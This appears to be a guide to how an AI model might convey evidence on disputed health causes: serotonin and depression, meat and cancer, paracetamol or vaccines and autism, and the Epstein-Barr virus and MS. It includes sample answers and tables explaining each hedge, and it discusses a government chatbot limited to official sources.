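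The same study found that genes linked to depression overlap with the targets of antidepressants. The analysis couldn't show whether the drugs counteract the genetic risk or add to it, so the overlap doesn't clearly support the serotonin theory. In one of the analyses, the gene with the strongest link was for a dopamine receptor.

Some of the best evidence on what causes depression concerns stressful events, because researchers have compared identical twins, who share their genes and usually their upbringing. *Causal Relationship Between Stressful Life Events and the Onset of Major Depression* (Kendler, Karkowski and Prescott, 1999) reports on female twins followed for a year. The odds of becoming depressed were 5.64 times as high in a month with a stressful event as in a month without one. Within identical pairs, the ratio fell to 3.58. The paper estimates that about a third of the association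 was not causal, because people prone to depression are also more likely to experience stressful events.

A similar correction applies to childhood maltreatment. Baldwin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Childhood Maltreatment and Mental Health Problems*, combined 34 studies that used twins, siblings or other methods to reduce confounding. With these methods, the association with later mental health problems fell from 0.56 to 0.31 standard deviations, still clearly above zero. The figure covers mental health problems in general, so a model shouldn't present it as the effect on depression alone.

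Medical illness is harder to assess. Hackett and Pickles (2014) combined 61 studies and found that 31% of people had depression at some point in the five years after a stroke. That is well above the usual rate, but brain damage, disability and job loss could each contribute, and a twin comparison can't separate them.

A few medicines provide clearer evidence. Musselman, Lawson and colleagues (2001) gave cancer patients interferon, a drug that activates the immune system, with either the SSRI paroxetine or a placebo. Major depression developed in 9 of 20 patients on the placebo and 2 of 18 on paroxetine. The SSRI therefore seems to have prevented depression even though the trigger was interferon, not a pre-existing serotonin deficit. But interferon also lowers tryptophan, so serotonin may still be one step between the drug and the depression.

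### One diagnosis, several routes

Doctors diagnose major depression from symptoms. Under the standard American criteria, a person needs at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. 227 combinations qualify, and two patients can have only one symptom in common. One patient may sleep badly and lose weight while another oversleeps and gains weight. The criteria do not require patients' symptoms to have the same cause.

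*From Monoamines to Systems Psychiatry* (Tanaka, 2025) argues that depression includes several biological patterns, such as one with high inflammation and another with disturbed body clocks. If so, a study that averages all patients could miss a serotonin problem that only a few have. Tanaka admits that researchers rarely design trials around such groups, and it isn't yet clear how many groups exist.

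The genetic studies are a reason not to overstate this. In the Scottish study, the genetic correlation was 0.85 between depression that began before and after age 40, and 0.87 between single and repeated episodes, where 1 would mean that the same genetic influences were at work. These forms of depression therefore share most of their inherited risk, though different events may set them off. The evidence supports little more than the statement "Depression may have several causes, and doctors can't yet sort patients by cause."

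### What explanations do to people

People often offer biological explanations to reduce blame. *The 'Side Effects' of Medicalization* (Kvaale, Haslam and Gottdiener, 2013) combined 28 experiments on psychological problems in general and found that such explanations reduced blame by about a third of a standard deviation, but also increased pessimism about recovery by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

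Most of that research asked people about someone else. Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014) gave students who had been depressed themselves a fake biological test and told some of them that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression. Those students blamed themselves as much as the others did, but they expected their depression to take a worse course, were less confident that they could manage their moods, and thought that medication would work better for them than psychotherapy.

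The experiment was small and measured attitudes straight after the test, not recovery or later treatment choices. Moncrieff and colleagues suggest that the chemical imbalance idea may even keep people on antidepressants for life, but their review didn't examine this. The pessimism may also be avoidable. In *Fixable or Fate?* (2013), Lebowitz, Ahn and Nolen-Hoeksema found that people with depressive symptoms became less pessimistic after learning that the biology of depression can change.

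Correcting the idea can also upset people. *Where do "chemical imbalance" beliefs come from?* (2025) reports that after the 2022 review, many people felt that advertisers and their own doctors had duped them. A model can give the evidence without suggesting that the user was foolish to believe the theory or that her doctor lied.

### A recommended answer

Here is an answer of about 150 words to "Is my depression a chemical imbalance?"

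"Probably not, if you mean that low serotonin caused it. In more than 50 years of research, scientists have not consistently found low serotonin in people with depression, and no routine test can show the level in your brain. Serotonin may matter in some people. Reducing it for a few hours lowered mood in people who had recovered from depression, but not in most people who had never been depressed.

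The evidence is stronger for stressful events, mistreatment in childhood, inherited differences, and some illnesses and medicines. More than one may be involved, and nobody can work out how much each contributed in your case. If your depression began after a new illness or medicine, it's worth telling your doctor, because treating the illness or changing the medicine may help.

Depression is not your fault, and a biological cause would not make it permanent. Antidepressants and talking therapy each help some people, and you can try either without knowing the cause.

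| Hedge | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| "Probably not" | None of the six lines of evidence gives consistent support. A flat "no" would be too strong because researchers can't yet measure brain serotonin well. |
| "without finding it consistently" | Blood and spinal fluid studies found no association, but the study of serotonin release in 17 patients did find a difference. |
| "may matter in some people" | Depletion had a large effect in recovered patients, but the studies were small and earlier treatment could explain it. |
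| "not in most people" | Most healthy volunteers showed no effect, but there was a modest one in 75 people with a family history. |
| "More than one may be involved" | Each cause has its own evidence, but much less is known about how they combine. |
| "nobody can work out how much" | Nobody can observe how this person's life would have gone without the event or the genes. |
| "may help" | Treating an illness or changing a medicine sometimes relieves depression, but the timing may also be a coincidence. |
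| "each help some people" | About 15 in 100 people have a large improvement because of the drug. Many trials of talking therapy used a waiting list for comparison, which can exaggerate the benefit. |

The answer leaves out heritability, which doesn't apply to one person, and brain imaging, which would add several sentences without changing anything she might do.

### When the user may stop taking medication

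Suppose the user writes, "If it isn't a chemical imbalance, can I stop my antidepressants?" The science is the same, but a wrong impression could now do more harm, so the advice should come first:

"I wouldn't stop suddenly, or change the dose before talking to whoever prescribes them. The doubts about serotonin don't show whether your antidepressant is helping you. In a British trial of long-term users who felt well enough to consider stopping, 56 in 100 of those who came off the drug relapsed within a year, compared with 39 in 100 of those who stayed on it. Many people can stop, but stopping raises the risk of relapse. You might also get withdrawal symptoms, such as dizziness or anxiety, which can feel like the depression returning. Coming off slowly may make them milder. If you have thoughts of suicide, I urge you to get emergency help now."

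The answer cuts the serotonin evidence to one sentence because it has little bearing on the decision. The relapse figures come from Lewis, Marston and colleagues (2021), who randomly assigned 478 patients to continue their antidepressant or to taper it and switch to a placebo. This user needs those figures, but they apply only to people like those in the trial. Someone who is still depressed, or who started the drug a month ago, needs a different answer, so the model should ask how long she has taken it and how she is now. Some of the recorded relapses may have been withdrawal symptoms that looked like depression.

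The answer gives no percentage for withdrawal because the available figures may not apply to a long-term user. Henssler, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) found symptoms in about 31% of people who stopped an antidepressant and 17% of those who stopped a placebo, but many of the studies followed people who had taken the drugs for only weeks or months. The risk after several years may be higher. The sentence about coming off slowly uses "may" because few good trials have compared fast and slow tapering. "Don't stop suddenly" needs no hedge because waiting to speak to a prescriber usually does little harm, but if the drug seems to be causing a dangerous reaction, she needs medical help the same day.

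## Nutrition: whether red and processed meat cause disease

Experts disagree about whether GRADE suits nutrition research at all, whereas part of the serotonin dispute was about how the reviewers had adapted it. The experts' answer affects whether they tell people to eat less meat. Since 2015, three groups have drawn different conclusions from much the same studies. One classed bacon and ham as a cause of cancer, another advised people to keep eating their usual amount, and the third gave the evidence two stars out of five.

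Red meat is the meat of mammals, such as beef, pork and lamb. Processed meat is meat that producers have salted, cured, smoked or otherwise treated to add flavour or make it last, such as ham, bacon and sausages.

### Why diet is hard to study

Most of the evidence comes from cohort studies, most of which rely on people's own reports of what they eat. *Health effects associated with consumption of unprocessed red meat* (Lescinsky, Afshin and colleagues, 2022) covers 55 reports, 42 of which used questionnaires that ask how often a person eats each food on a list. People misremember, and many cohorts asked only once before following them for years. Random errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

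Meat eaters also tend to differ from other people in weight, smoking and drinking. Researchers adjust for these differences, but it isn't always clear which adjustments are right. If giving up meat makes people lose weight, and the weight loss prevents cancer, then adjusting for weight removes part of the effect researchers want to measure. But if heavier people just happen to eat more meat, failing to adjust for weight leaves the result confounded.

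The effect of giving up ham may also depend on what replaces it, since lentils may not have the same effect as white bread and jam. In February 2026, Dunneram and colleagues published data on 1.8 million people in nine cohorts. Compared with meat eaters, people who ate fish but no meat had a 15% lower risk of bowel cancer, vegetarians had no clear advantage, and vegans had a 40% higher risk. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at vegetarian and other diets*, one epidemiologist suggested that vegans might get too little calcium. Others pointed out that the study included few vegans and that the meat eaters didn't eat much meat. A model given only the vegan result might generate the claim that meat protects against bowel cancer.

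A long trial would remove most of these problems, but bowel cancer takes many years to develop and few people would keep to an assigned diet for that long. The largest relevant trial, the Women's Health Initiative, tested a low-fat diet. According to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, the women on that diet cut their red meat by only 20% relative to the comparison group. A trial with such a small difference could easily miss a modest effect of meat.

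### IARC: can meat cause cancer?

In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), brought together 22 experts from 10 countries, according to UICC's *IARC Monographs evaluate consumption of red meat and processed meat* (2015). They assessed more than 800 studies of cancer in people, as well as animal and laboratory research. They classified processed meat as "carcinogenic to humans" (Group 1) and red meat as "probably carcinogenic" (Group 2A).

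WHO's *Carcinogenicity of red and processed meat* (2026) explains that these groups describe a *hazard*, meaning how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, rather than the *risk*, meaning how likely cancer is at a given level of exposure. People often wrongly conclude that bacon is as dangerous as cigarettes because processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times over, while IARC's *What is the outcome of the Volume 114 evaluation?* puts the increase in colorectal cancer risk from eating 50 grams of processed meat a day at a little under 20% and calls the risk small. It adds that the risk still matters for public health because so many people eat meat.

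IARC and GRADE also use "probably" differently. IARC put red meat in Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic to humans", partly because there was strong evidence of how it could cause cancer, although the evidence in people was "limited". In GRADE's standard sentences, "probably" means moderate certainty about an effect. A model that copies IARC's "probably" into a GRADE-style sentence changes the word's meaning.

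### NutriRECS: should people eat less?

The NutriRECS consortium, whose members included GRADE co-creator Gordon Guyatt, asked whether adults should eat less meat for their own health, leaving aside animal welfare and the environment. *Unprocessed red meat and processed meat consumption* (Johnston, Zeraatkar and colleagues, 2019) reports that a panel of 14 suggested adults continue to eat as much red meat as they do now, and made the same recommendation for processed meat. Both recommendations were weak, and the panel rated the evidence as low certainty. It voted 11 to 3 for each, and the minority favoured a weak recommendation to eat less.

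The panel's reviewers estimated what would happen if people ate three fewer servings a week:

| Outcome | Less red meat | Less processed meat |
|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes, over about 11 years | 6 fewer cases per 1,000 people (low certainty) | 12 fewer (very low) |
| Death from heart and circulatory disease, over about 11 years | 4 fewer deaths per 1,000 (very low) | 4 fewer (very low) |
| Death from cancer, over a lifetime | 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 (low) | 8 fewer (low) |

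These figures come from cohort studies. The reviewers also found 12 trials of red meat, with about 54,000 participants, which suggested little or no effect. They found no trial in which the groups' intake of processed meat differed by even one serving a week.

The panel also weighed people's preferences, and its review found that meat eaters enjoy meat and are mostly unwilling to give it up. Someone who accepts every number in the table could still reasonably disagree with the recommendation, because preventing 12 cases of diabetes per 1,000 people may seem worth eating a little less processed meat.

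Johnston and colleagues went further and called meat "unlikely to be a causal factor". They reasoned that if meat were harmful, studies of meat itself should find larger effects than studies of whole diets containing less meat, but they found the opposite. But diets with less meat often also contain more vegetables and fibre, which may protect people too. Studies of whole diets could therefore find larger effects even if meat is harmful, and low certainty isn't evidence that meat is harmless.

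*Reviews find little evidence of adverse effects from meat consumption* (2019) reports that an editorial published with the guideline called it "sure to be controversial". Before publication, a group of researchers and doctors, including Walter Willett and Frank Hu of Harvard, had asked the journal to hold the papers back.

### Burden of Proof: what is the smallest likely effect?

Researchers at the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation developed the Burden of Proof method to produce cautious estimates. They fit a curve that shows how risk changes with intake, then calculate a range around it that widens when studies disagree. They average the edge of the range closest to no effect over typical intakes, and use that average to assign a rating of one to five stars.

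Lescinsky and colleagues estimated that eating 50 grams of unprocessed red meat a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by 30%, with a range from 1% to 64%. Their cautious estimate, averaged over typical intakes, was an increase of "at least 6%" for bowel cancer, at least 3% for breast cancer, and at least 1% each for type 2 diabetes and heart disease. They gave all four links two stars and the link with stroke one.

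For processed meat, Haile, Harding and McGlaughlin (2025), in *Health effects associated with consumption of processed meat, sugar-sweetened beverages*, reported increases in risk of at least 7% for bowel cancer and 11% for type 2 diabetes, again with two stars each. The central estimates at 50 grams a day were 26% and 30%, according to Green Queen's *No Amount of Processed Meat is ‘Safe’ for Health, Finds Major Review*.

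*Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* omits the words "at least" when it cites the same study as showing "11% higher type 2 diabetes risk and 7% higher colorectal cancer risk". A model that learned the figures from that sentence would give the lowest plausible effect as the best estimate.

Like the Task Force's letter grades, the stars combine the size of an effect with how certain it is. A link needs a cautious estimate of more than about a 15% increase in risk to get three stars, and about 86% to get five. If researchers proved that processed meat raises the risk of bowel cancer by exactly 10%, the link would still get two stars, which the scale defines as "weak evidence". The link between smoking and lung cancer got five, as Scientific American reported, partly because the effect is so large.

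Critics on the other side of the debate think the method isn't cautious enough. *Unacceptable use of substandard metrics in policy decisions* points out that most of the red meat studies asked people about their diet only once and adjusted only moderately for confounding. The method tests for bias by comparing weaker studies with stronger ones, so it can't correct a flaw that nearly all of them share. In the red meat analyses, it made no correction for study design. "At least 6%" is therefore a lower limit only if the studies as a group are sound.

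### The current US guidelines

The *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, list red meat among the protein foods people should eat. They also advise people to keep saturated fat below 10% of their calories, choose meat with few or no chemical additives, and avoid highly processed foods that are salty or sweet. They don't mention cancer or refer to processed meat by name.

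The government had an advisory committee's report but commissioned new reviews. *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030* rejects the committee's proposal to emphasise beans, peas and lentils while reducing red and processed meat. It lists another proposal, to limit both kinds of meat, as partly adopted. Its main objection was to the committee's approach of viewing all the evidence through a "health equity lens", not to any particular study of meat.

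The National Cattlemen's Beef Association welcomed the guidelines. The American Society for Nutrition criticised a lack of transparency about how the new reviews were done. In *Health and science professionals question scientific basis of 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, one nutrition researcher says that most of the reviews' authors had ties to the meat, dairy or supplement industries. The American Heart Association later published its own advice to eat more plant protein in place of meat.

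Some coverage overstated the change. Scientific American wrote that the guidelines call on Americans to eat more red meat. The guidelines recommend more protein than before and name red meat as one source among many. People may well eat more red meat as a result, but the guidelines don't specifically recommend that.

A model that only repeated official US advice would have changed its answer in January 2026, although the evidence had hardly changed. Models should report the guidelines as advice, give their date, and describe the evidence separately.

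| Verdict | Question | Processed meat | Red meat |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Can it cause cancer? | Yes | Probably |
| NutriRECS, 2019 | Should adults eat less for their own health? | No (weak recommendation, low certainty) | No (weak recommendation, low certainty) |
| Burden of Proof, 2022 and 2025 | What is the smallest effect that fits the data? | At least 7% more bowel cancer | At least 6% more bowel cancer |
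| US guidelines, 2026 | What should Americans eat? | Not named | Included among protein foods |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing answers to different questions. Someone can consistently believe that processed meat causes some cancer and that a person who loves bacon may reasonably keep eating it. But IARC's statement that processed meat causes cancer does contradict the NutriRECS view that it probably doesn't, mostly because the two groups disagree about how far to trust cohort studies.

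### Should GRADE apply unchanged to diet?

The best reason to keep GRADE as it is comes from past mistakes. In cohort studies, people who ate more foods rich in beta carotene had less lung cancer. But in two large trials in the 1990s, smokers who took beta carotene pills got more lung cancer than those who didn't. The trials showed how risky it was to act on the association, although they tested pills and so didn't prove the cohort studies wrong about food. GRADE starts evidence from cohort studies at low certainty to allow for this kind of surprise. It would also be odd for "moderate" certainty to mean something weaker for meat than for a drug.

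The main objection is that GRADE can't distinguish well between claims about diet, because it rates the evidence for nearly all of them as low or very low, as it does for most other suspected causes. *A comprehensive evaluation of epidemiological evidence on processed meat intake*, for example, reports that in 17 cohort studies, people who ate the most processed meat had a 25% higher risk of type 2 diabetes than those who ate the least, but the evidence was rated very low. Critics also say GRADE gives too little weight to laboratory evidence of how a food causes harm, which was important to IARC's decision on red meat.

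Some researchers have therefore modified GRADE. NutriGrade, published in 2016, scores evidence out of ten and lets cohort studies reach the top category. Other researchers keep GRADE and use the ROBINS-I checklist, though the evidence usually still ends up rated low.

Small choices of method can change how a review rates the evidence. *Intake of Unprocessed and Processed Meat and the Association with Cardiovascular Disease* compares three reviews of meat and stroke. Two rated the evidence moderate because they had tested whether risk rose with each extra portion. The third compared only high and low intakes and rated the evidence low.

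The critics are right that GRADE doesn't separate stronger from weaker evidence well here, but a more generous scale wouldn't make the diet questionnaires more accurate. A model can avoid taking sides by naming the scale ("low certainty under GRADE, which starts all observational studies at low") and then giving the reason for doubt.

### From relative to absolute risk

"Processed meat raises your risk of bowel cancer by 18%" is IARC's figure for 50 grams a day, or about two slices of ham. To turn it into an absolute risk:

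1. Find the baseline. About 4% of Americans get bowel cancer at some point in their lives, or 40 in 1,000.
2. Multiply by the relative risk: 40 × 1.18 = 47.2.
3. Subtract the baseline: 47.2 − 40 = 7.2.

If 1,000 people ate that much every day, about 7 more of them would get bowel cancer, assuming the whole association is causal.

The 4% baseline is slightly too high because it includes people who eat processed meat. If the average American eats about 25 grams a day, the risk for someone who eats none is nearer 3.7%. The added risk from eating processed meat is still about 7 in 1,000, so the correction isn't worth explaining to a user.

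The choice of relative risk matters more. The cautious Burden of Proof figure of 7% gives about 3 extra cases per 1,000, and the central estimate of 26% gives about 10. Saying "around 3 to 10 in 1,000" is more honest than saying "7.2". That range is similar to the NutriRECS estimates for cancer, which were at most 8 fewer cases or deaths per 1,000 for three fewer servings a week. The panel that advised people to keep eating meat as before and the agency that called processed meat a carcinogen were describing effects of roughly the same size.

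### Nutrimedia's verdicts for the public

Nutrimedia, a Spanish website, has tried to turn GRADE ratings into verdicts that anyone can understand. Its team takes a claim from the news, an advertisement or a reader's question, finds the best available reviews and rates the evidence (Rabassa, Alonso-Coello and Casino, *Nutrimedia*, 2020). High certainty leads to "true" or "false", moderate to "probably true" or "probably false", and low to "possibly true" or "possibly false". When certainty is very low or there are no studies, the verdict is "uncertain". Of the first 30 claims, the team rated 14 "uncertain" and only one, about a cholesterol-lowering drink, "true".

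A developer could borrow several features of this site. Each verdict has one meaning, a verdict can be "uncertain", and most verdicts have a plain summary and the numbers below them.

For the claim "Meat is carcinogenic", the team found that processed meat "probably" increases the risk of bowel cancer and that red meat "may" do so. The site uses the lowest rating for its overall verdict, so the verdict was "possibly true", which understates the evidence on processed meat. The ratings also depend on the team. NutriRECS rated the evidence on processed meat and cancer as low or very low, whereas this team rated it as moderate, even though both teams used GRADE and shared a member, Pablo Alonso-Coello.

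The site doesn't always follow its own rules, either. The published table labels three claims with low-certainty evidence "probably false" instead of "possibly false". One is the claim that antioxidant supplements prevent disease, which appears beside a statement that they "may reduce" the risk. At least some of these labels are probably mistakes, but they show that a model trained on such labels should also be given the evidence behind them.

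### A recommended answer

Here is an answer to "Does meat cause cancer, and should I stop eating it?"

"Processed meat, such as bacon, ham and sausages, probably causes some cases of bowel cancer. Fresh red meat, such as beef and pork, may too, but the evidence is weaker. The risk to any one person is small. About 40 in 1,000 Americans get bowel cancer at some point. If all 1,000 ate two slices of ham every day, the number might be 43 to 50.

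Experts disagree about how seriously to take the evidence that red and processed meat cause disease. No trial has been long enough to settle the question, so researchers mostly ask people what they eat and see who gets ill. People who eat a lot of meat often differ in other ways, such as smoking more, which makes it hard to tell whether the meat made them ill. The World Health Organization's cancer agency has concluded that processed meat causes cancer. Another panel thought the evidence was too weak to ask people to change what they eat.

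"You don't need to give up meat because of this. If you eat processed meat most days, I would cut down and have fish or beans instead. If you eat it once a week, you would gain much less from cutting down. Bowel screening is better proven to save lives, so I would take it up when it's offered."

"Probably" is weaker than IARC's verdict and stronger than that of NutriRECS. The link with bowel cancer is consistent, and there is evidence on how processed meat could cause it, but the cohort studies may share a bias. The range of 43 to 50 comes from the two Burden of Proof estimates. "Much less to gain" has no number because the result of a simple calculation, about 1 extra case in 1,000 for one serving a week, may be too low. Burden of Proof found that risk rises fastest at low intakes.

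The answer mentions what to eat instead because the benefit of eating less meat depends on it. It leaves out the US guidelines, which don't address cancer, but a user who asks why the government recommends red meat should hear about them. It also leaves out diabetes and heart disease, which a user with a family history of either might care about more. WHO is preparing a guideline on how much red and processed meat to eat, with new reviews of the evidence, so a model that can search should first check whether it has been published.

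## Origins of disease: paracetamol and autism, Epstein-Barr virus and multiple sclerosis

In September 2025, the US president told pregnant women to avoid paracetamol because of autism, although the largest study designed to separate the drug's effects from those of family background had found no sign that it causes autism. With multiple sclerosis (MS), the usual error is to understate the evidence. Many descriptions still call its cause unknown, although strong evidence since 2022 indicates that the common Epstein-Barr virus is involved in nearly every case.

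### Paracetamol in pregnancy

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen or Tylenol, is the painkiller doctors most often recommend in pregnancy. In ordinary cohort studies, children whose mothers took it are slightly more likely to have autism. Alemany, Avella-García and colleagues (2021), in *Prenatal and postnatal exposure to acetaminophen*, combined data on about 74,000 children from six European cohorts. The odds of autism symptoms at or near a clinical level were 19% higher in the exposed children.

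But women take paracetamol for conditions such as fever, infection or migraine, which might themselves affect the baby. Genes could also produce the link. *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, a review from May 2026, cites a study of mothers' genetic scores for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). For each standard deviation increase in the score, the odds of taking paracetamol late in pregnancy were 11% higher. ADHD and autism share some of their inherited risk, so the same genes could make a mother more likely to take the drug and her child more likely to be autistic, even if the drug has no effect on autism risk.

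Ahlqvist and colleagues (2024) tested this with records of 2,480,797 children born in Sweden between 1995 and 2019, about 186,000 of whom had mothers recorded as taking paracetamol. Across all the children, the rate of autism diagnoses was 5% higher in the exposed group, a difference of about 9 in 10,000 children by age ten. The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had taken the drug in one pregnancy but not the other. The ratio of the rates fell to 0.98 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). If that result is unbiased, paracetamol adds at most about 5 cases per 10,000 children by age ten, and probably none.

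*Paracetamol in pregnancy*, a review from April 2026, gives the sibling result as 0.99, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.05. The discrepancy is harmless here, but it is a good reason for a model that can search to take its figures from the original paper.

The sibling comparison has weaknesses too. The Swedish records list only 7.5% of the children as exposed, but in surveys from several countries around half of pregnant women say they have taken paracetamol. So many of the "unexposed" siblings were probably exposed too, which would hide a real effect. The mother may also have had a high fever in one pregnancy and not in the other.

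The evidence is thinnest on long-term use. *Acetaminophen use during pregnancy and offspring attention deficit hyperactivity disorder* (Gustavson, Ystrom and colleagues, 2021) reported about twice the rate of ADHD in Norwegian children whose mothers had taken the drug for 29 days or more. Between siblings, the ratio was 1.06, with an interval of 0.51 to 2.05, so the result is compatible with both no effect and a doubling. Ahlqvist and colleagues found no sign among siblings that autism rose with the dose, but their dose records had the same gaps as their records of use.

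### The 2025 review and the announcement

In August 2025, Prada and colleagues published a review of 46 studies of paracetamol in pregnancy and children's development. Of these, 27 reported more developmental disorders in exposed children, 9 reported no link and 4 reported fewer disorders. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was consistent with a link and advised women to take the lowest effective dose for the shortest time.

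The reviewers did not pool the results, and a count of studies gives a small cohort as much weight as the Swedish one. Agreement among many studies also doesn't help if they share the same confounding, as with Hill's surgical patients. One of the reviewers, Andrea Baccarelli, had been a paid expert for families suing over the drug, and a federal judge had excluded his testimony in 2023. He disclosed this work. His paid role is a reason to read the review carefully, but the review's method is a better reason to doubt its conclusion.

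On 22 September 2025, President Trump told pregnant women not to take Tylenol unless they could not bear to go without it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to doctors the same day much more cautiously, describing an association but saying that nobody had established a causal relationship. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. later acknowledged that there was no proof of one, according to Techdirt, a technology site openly hostile to him. So a model that wrote "the US government says paracetamol causes autism" would report the president's speech but omit the FDA's letter.

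European regulators and the World Health Organization (WHO) said within days that the evidence did not show that paracetamol causes autism. In November 2025, an overview in the BMJ rated confidence in the existing reviews as low to critically low. In January 2026, D'Antonio and colleagues pooled the sibling studies and found a ratio of 0.98 (interval 0.93 to 1.03). Most of the children in that analysis came from the Swedish study, so the pooled result is hardly independent confirmation of that study.

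Here is an answer to "Does taking paracetamol in pregnancy cause autism?"

"Taking paracetamol (Tylenol) during pregnancy probably doesn't cause autism. Children whose mothers took it are slightly more likely to have autism. But in a Swedish study of 2.5 million children, the difference disappeared when researchers compared siblings, so family background probably explains it. Researchers know much less about the effects of taking it on most days for weeks."

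Paracetamol is still the usual choice for a fever or bad pain during pregnancy. It's best to take the lowest dose that works, and to talk to your doctor or midwife if you need it for more than a few days. Ibuprofen taken later in pregnancy can harm the baby, so it's important to ask before switching to it.

This answer is current as of December 2026. The US president advised against paracetamol in 2025, but European regulators did not. I would change this answer if a study with accurate records of each dose found that autism was more common in children exposed to more of the drug than their siblings were.

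### Why vaccines need a flat "no"

"Probably not" would be the wrong answer to whether childhood vaccines cause autism, because a parent who already half believes they do may take it as a reason to skip a vaccine. Psychiatric News Alert's *Autism Misinformation Remains Prevalent* (2026) reports that in a survey of 30,288 US adults in the winter of 2025–26, 26.6% believed that childhood vaccines probably or definitely cause autism.

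The best-known study, by Hviid and colleagues (2019), followed 657,461 Danish children. Those who had received the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the autism rate of those who had not (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). A WHO review in 2025 also found no link between vaccines and autism (*Media Monitor*, 2026).

That interval is wider than the one for the Swedish siblings, so a firmer answer about vaccines has to rest on other evidence. Ordinary cohort studies find a link between paracetamol and autism, and the case against a causal effect depends on explaining that link away with sibling comparisons and incomplete records. The large cohort studies of vaccines find no link. Vaccination records are also much better than records of a painkiller bought in a supermarket, and researchers in several countries have found the same result with different methods. The 1998 paper that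 started the scare described 12 children, and the journal retracted it.

In November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website to suggest that vaccines might cause autism, as Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) reports. The CDC objected that studies had not ruled out the possibility. No study can rule out every possible effect, so the same objection would apply to anything. This empty hedge did more harm than most because it replaced a clear, well-supported statement. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the administration was changing the childhood vaccine schedule, while Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

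An answer to "Do vaccines cause autism?" can be short:

"No. Researchers have compared vaccinated and unvaccinated children in several countries, including more than 650,000 children in Denmark, and autism was no more common in the vaccinated children. The CDC's website began to suggest otherwise in November 2025, but no new study had found a link, and the answer is still no as of December 2026. Changing that answer would take several large, careful studies that found more autism in vaccinated children, and more than 25 years of research has not produced them."

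The last sentence is not a hedge. It tells the reader how much evidence a new claim would have to overturn.

### A chatbot that may cite only the government

On 29 September 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot billed as giving answers "only from official government sources". Céline Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked it 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics. She reports in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* that it got some right and some wrong. She also notes that its health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, such as the CDC. Her questions at launch can't establish an error rate, especially since the chatbot's answers were already changing.

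Some of the chatbot's answers contradicted President Trump. *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (Legum, 2026) reports that it rejected his claim that the United States required "72 jabs" for children. It replied that the CDC gives guidance to clinicians, and that with combination vaccines children need fewer injections than the number of diseases covered. On the first day, the chatbot answered a question about grocery prices in the morning, refused it in the afternoon and was answering such questions again by the evening. According to *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), it answered a question about fraud in the 2020 election on the first day and declined it on the second, and it was unclear whether officials had changed its settings.

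The rule about sources worked well for the "72 jabs" claim because the official records were sound and only the politician's claim was wrong. It can't prevent errors when officials rewrite the records. A chatbot limited to government sources could accurately summarise the CDC's new text on autism and still mislead a parent. On paracetamol, its answer would depend on whether it retrieved the president's remarks or the FDA's letter.

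The official label can make this worse. KFF's *AI in Health Care Moves Toward More Autonomous Roles* (2026) describes research in which people were more willing to share false claims when the claims were attributed to authoritative sources.

### Should a model defer to official bodies?

There is a good case for deferring to agencies. They employ specialists who can spend months on one question, and regulators sometimes see unpublished trial data. Models are worse than experts at recognising weak evidence, as the comparison with Cochrane reviews showed, and a mistake by a popular model reaches millions of people. A fixed rule to defer also makes it harder for a persistent user to talk the model out of a sound answer.

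The argument against deferring to official bodies is that they disagree with each other and change their positions for reasons other than evidence. In September 2025, a model that deferred to the local authorities would have given an American woman and a German woman different accounts of paracetamol. Such a model also has no answer when the medical profession stops trusting the usual authority. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many US paediatricians say they can no longer direct families to the CDC, and that some are writing their own guidance.

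On the day America.gov launched, Kennedy told an audience that AI would free Americans from officials who tell them to trust the experts. The bioethicist Zeke Emanuel replied that a model draws on the medical literature, so its users are getting medical expertise anyway (Perrone, 2026, *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts*). Emanuel is right about a model that can use the whole literature, but a developer can restrict its sources, as America.gov's developers did.

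A reasonable compromise is for the model to defer to official advice but treat official statements about causes as one kind of evidence. Only the government can say which vaccines it recommends, so a model asked about this should report the recommendations and their date. If the user asks whether vaccines cause autism, the model should consider how the agency reached its view, whether bodies in other countries agree, and whether new studies came out before the view changed. The CDC's new text on autism does badly on all three.

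Under this compromise, a model will sometimes contradict an agency that is right. To limit that risk, a developer could let the model contradict an agency on a causal question only when recent systematic reviews and several independent bodies also disagree with the agency. The model should then report both positions, so that readers aren't surprised when they find the official page.

### Epstein-Barr virus and multiple sclerosis

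In MS, the immune system attacks the insulation around nerve fibres in the brain and spinal cord. Epstein-Barr virus (EBV) causes glandular fever (infectious mononucleosis), though many people who catch the virus never notice. The virus stays in the body for life. Researchers had suspected for decades that it contributed to MS, but nearly all adults carry it, so it was hard to find uninfected people for comparison.

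Bjornevik and colleagues (2022) studied members of the US military, which tests them for HIV about every two years and stores the leftover blood serum. Among more than 10 million people who served between 1993 and 2013, 955 developed MS, and 801 of those had enough stored serum. According to *A role for the Epstein–Barr virus in multiple sclerosis aetiology?*, the researchers tested up to three samples from each patient and, for each patient, up to three from each of two similar people without MS.

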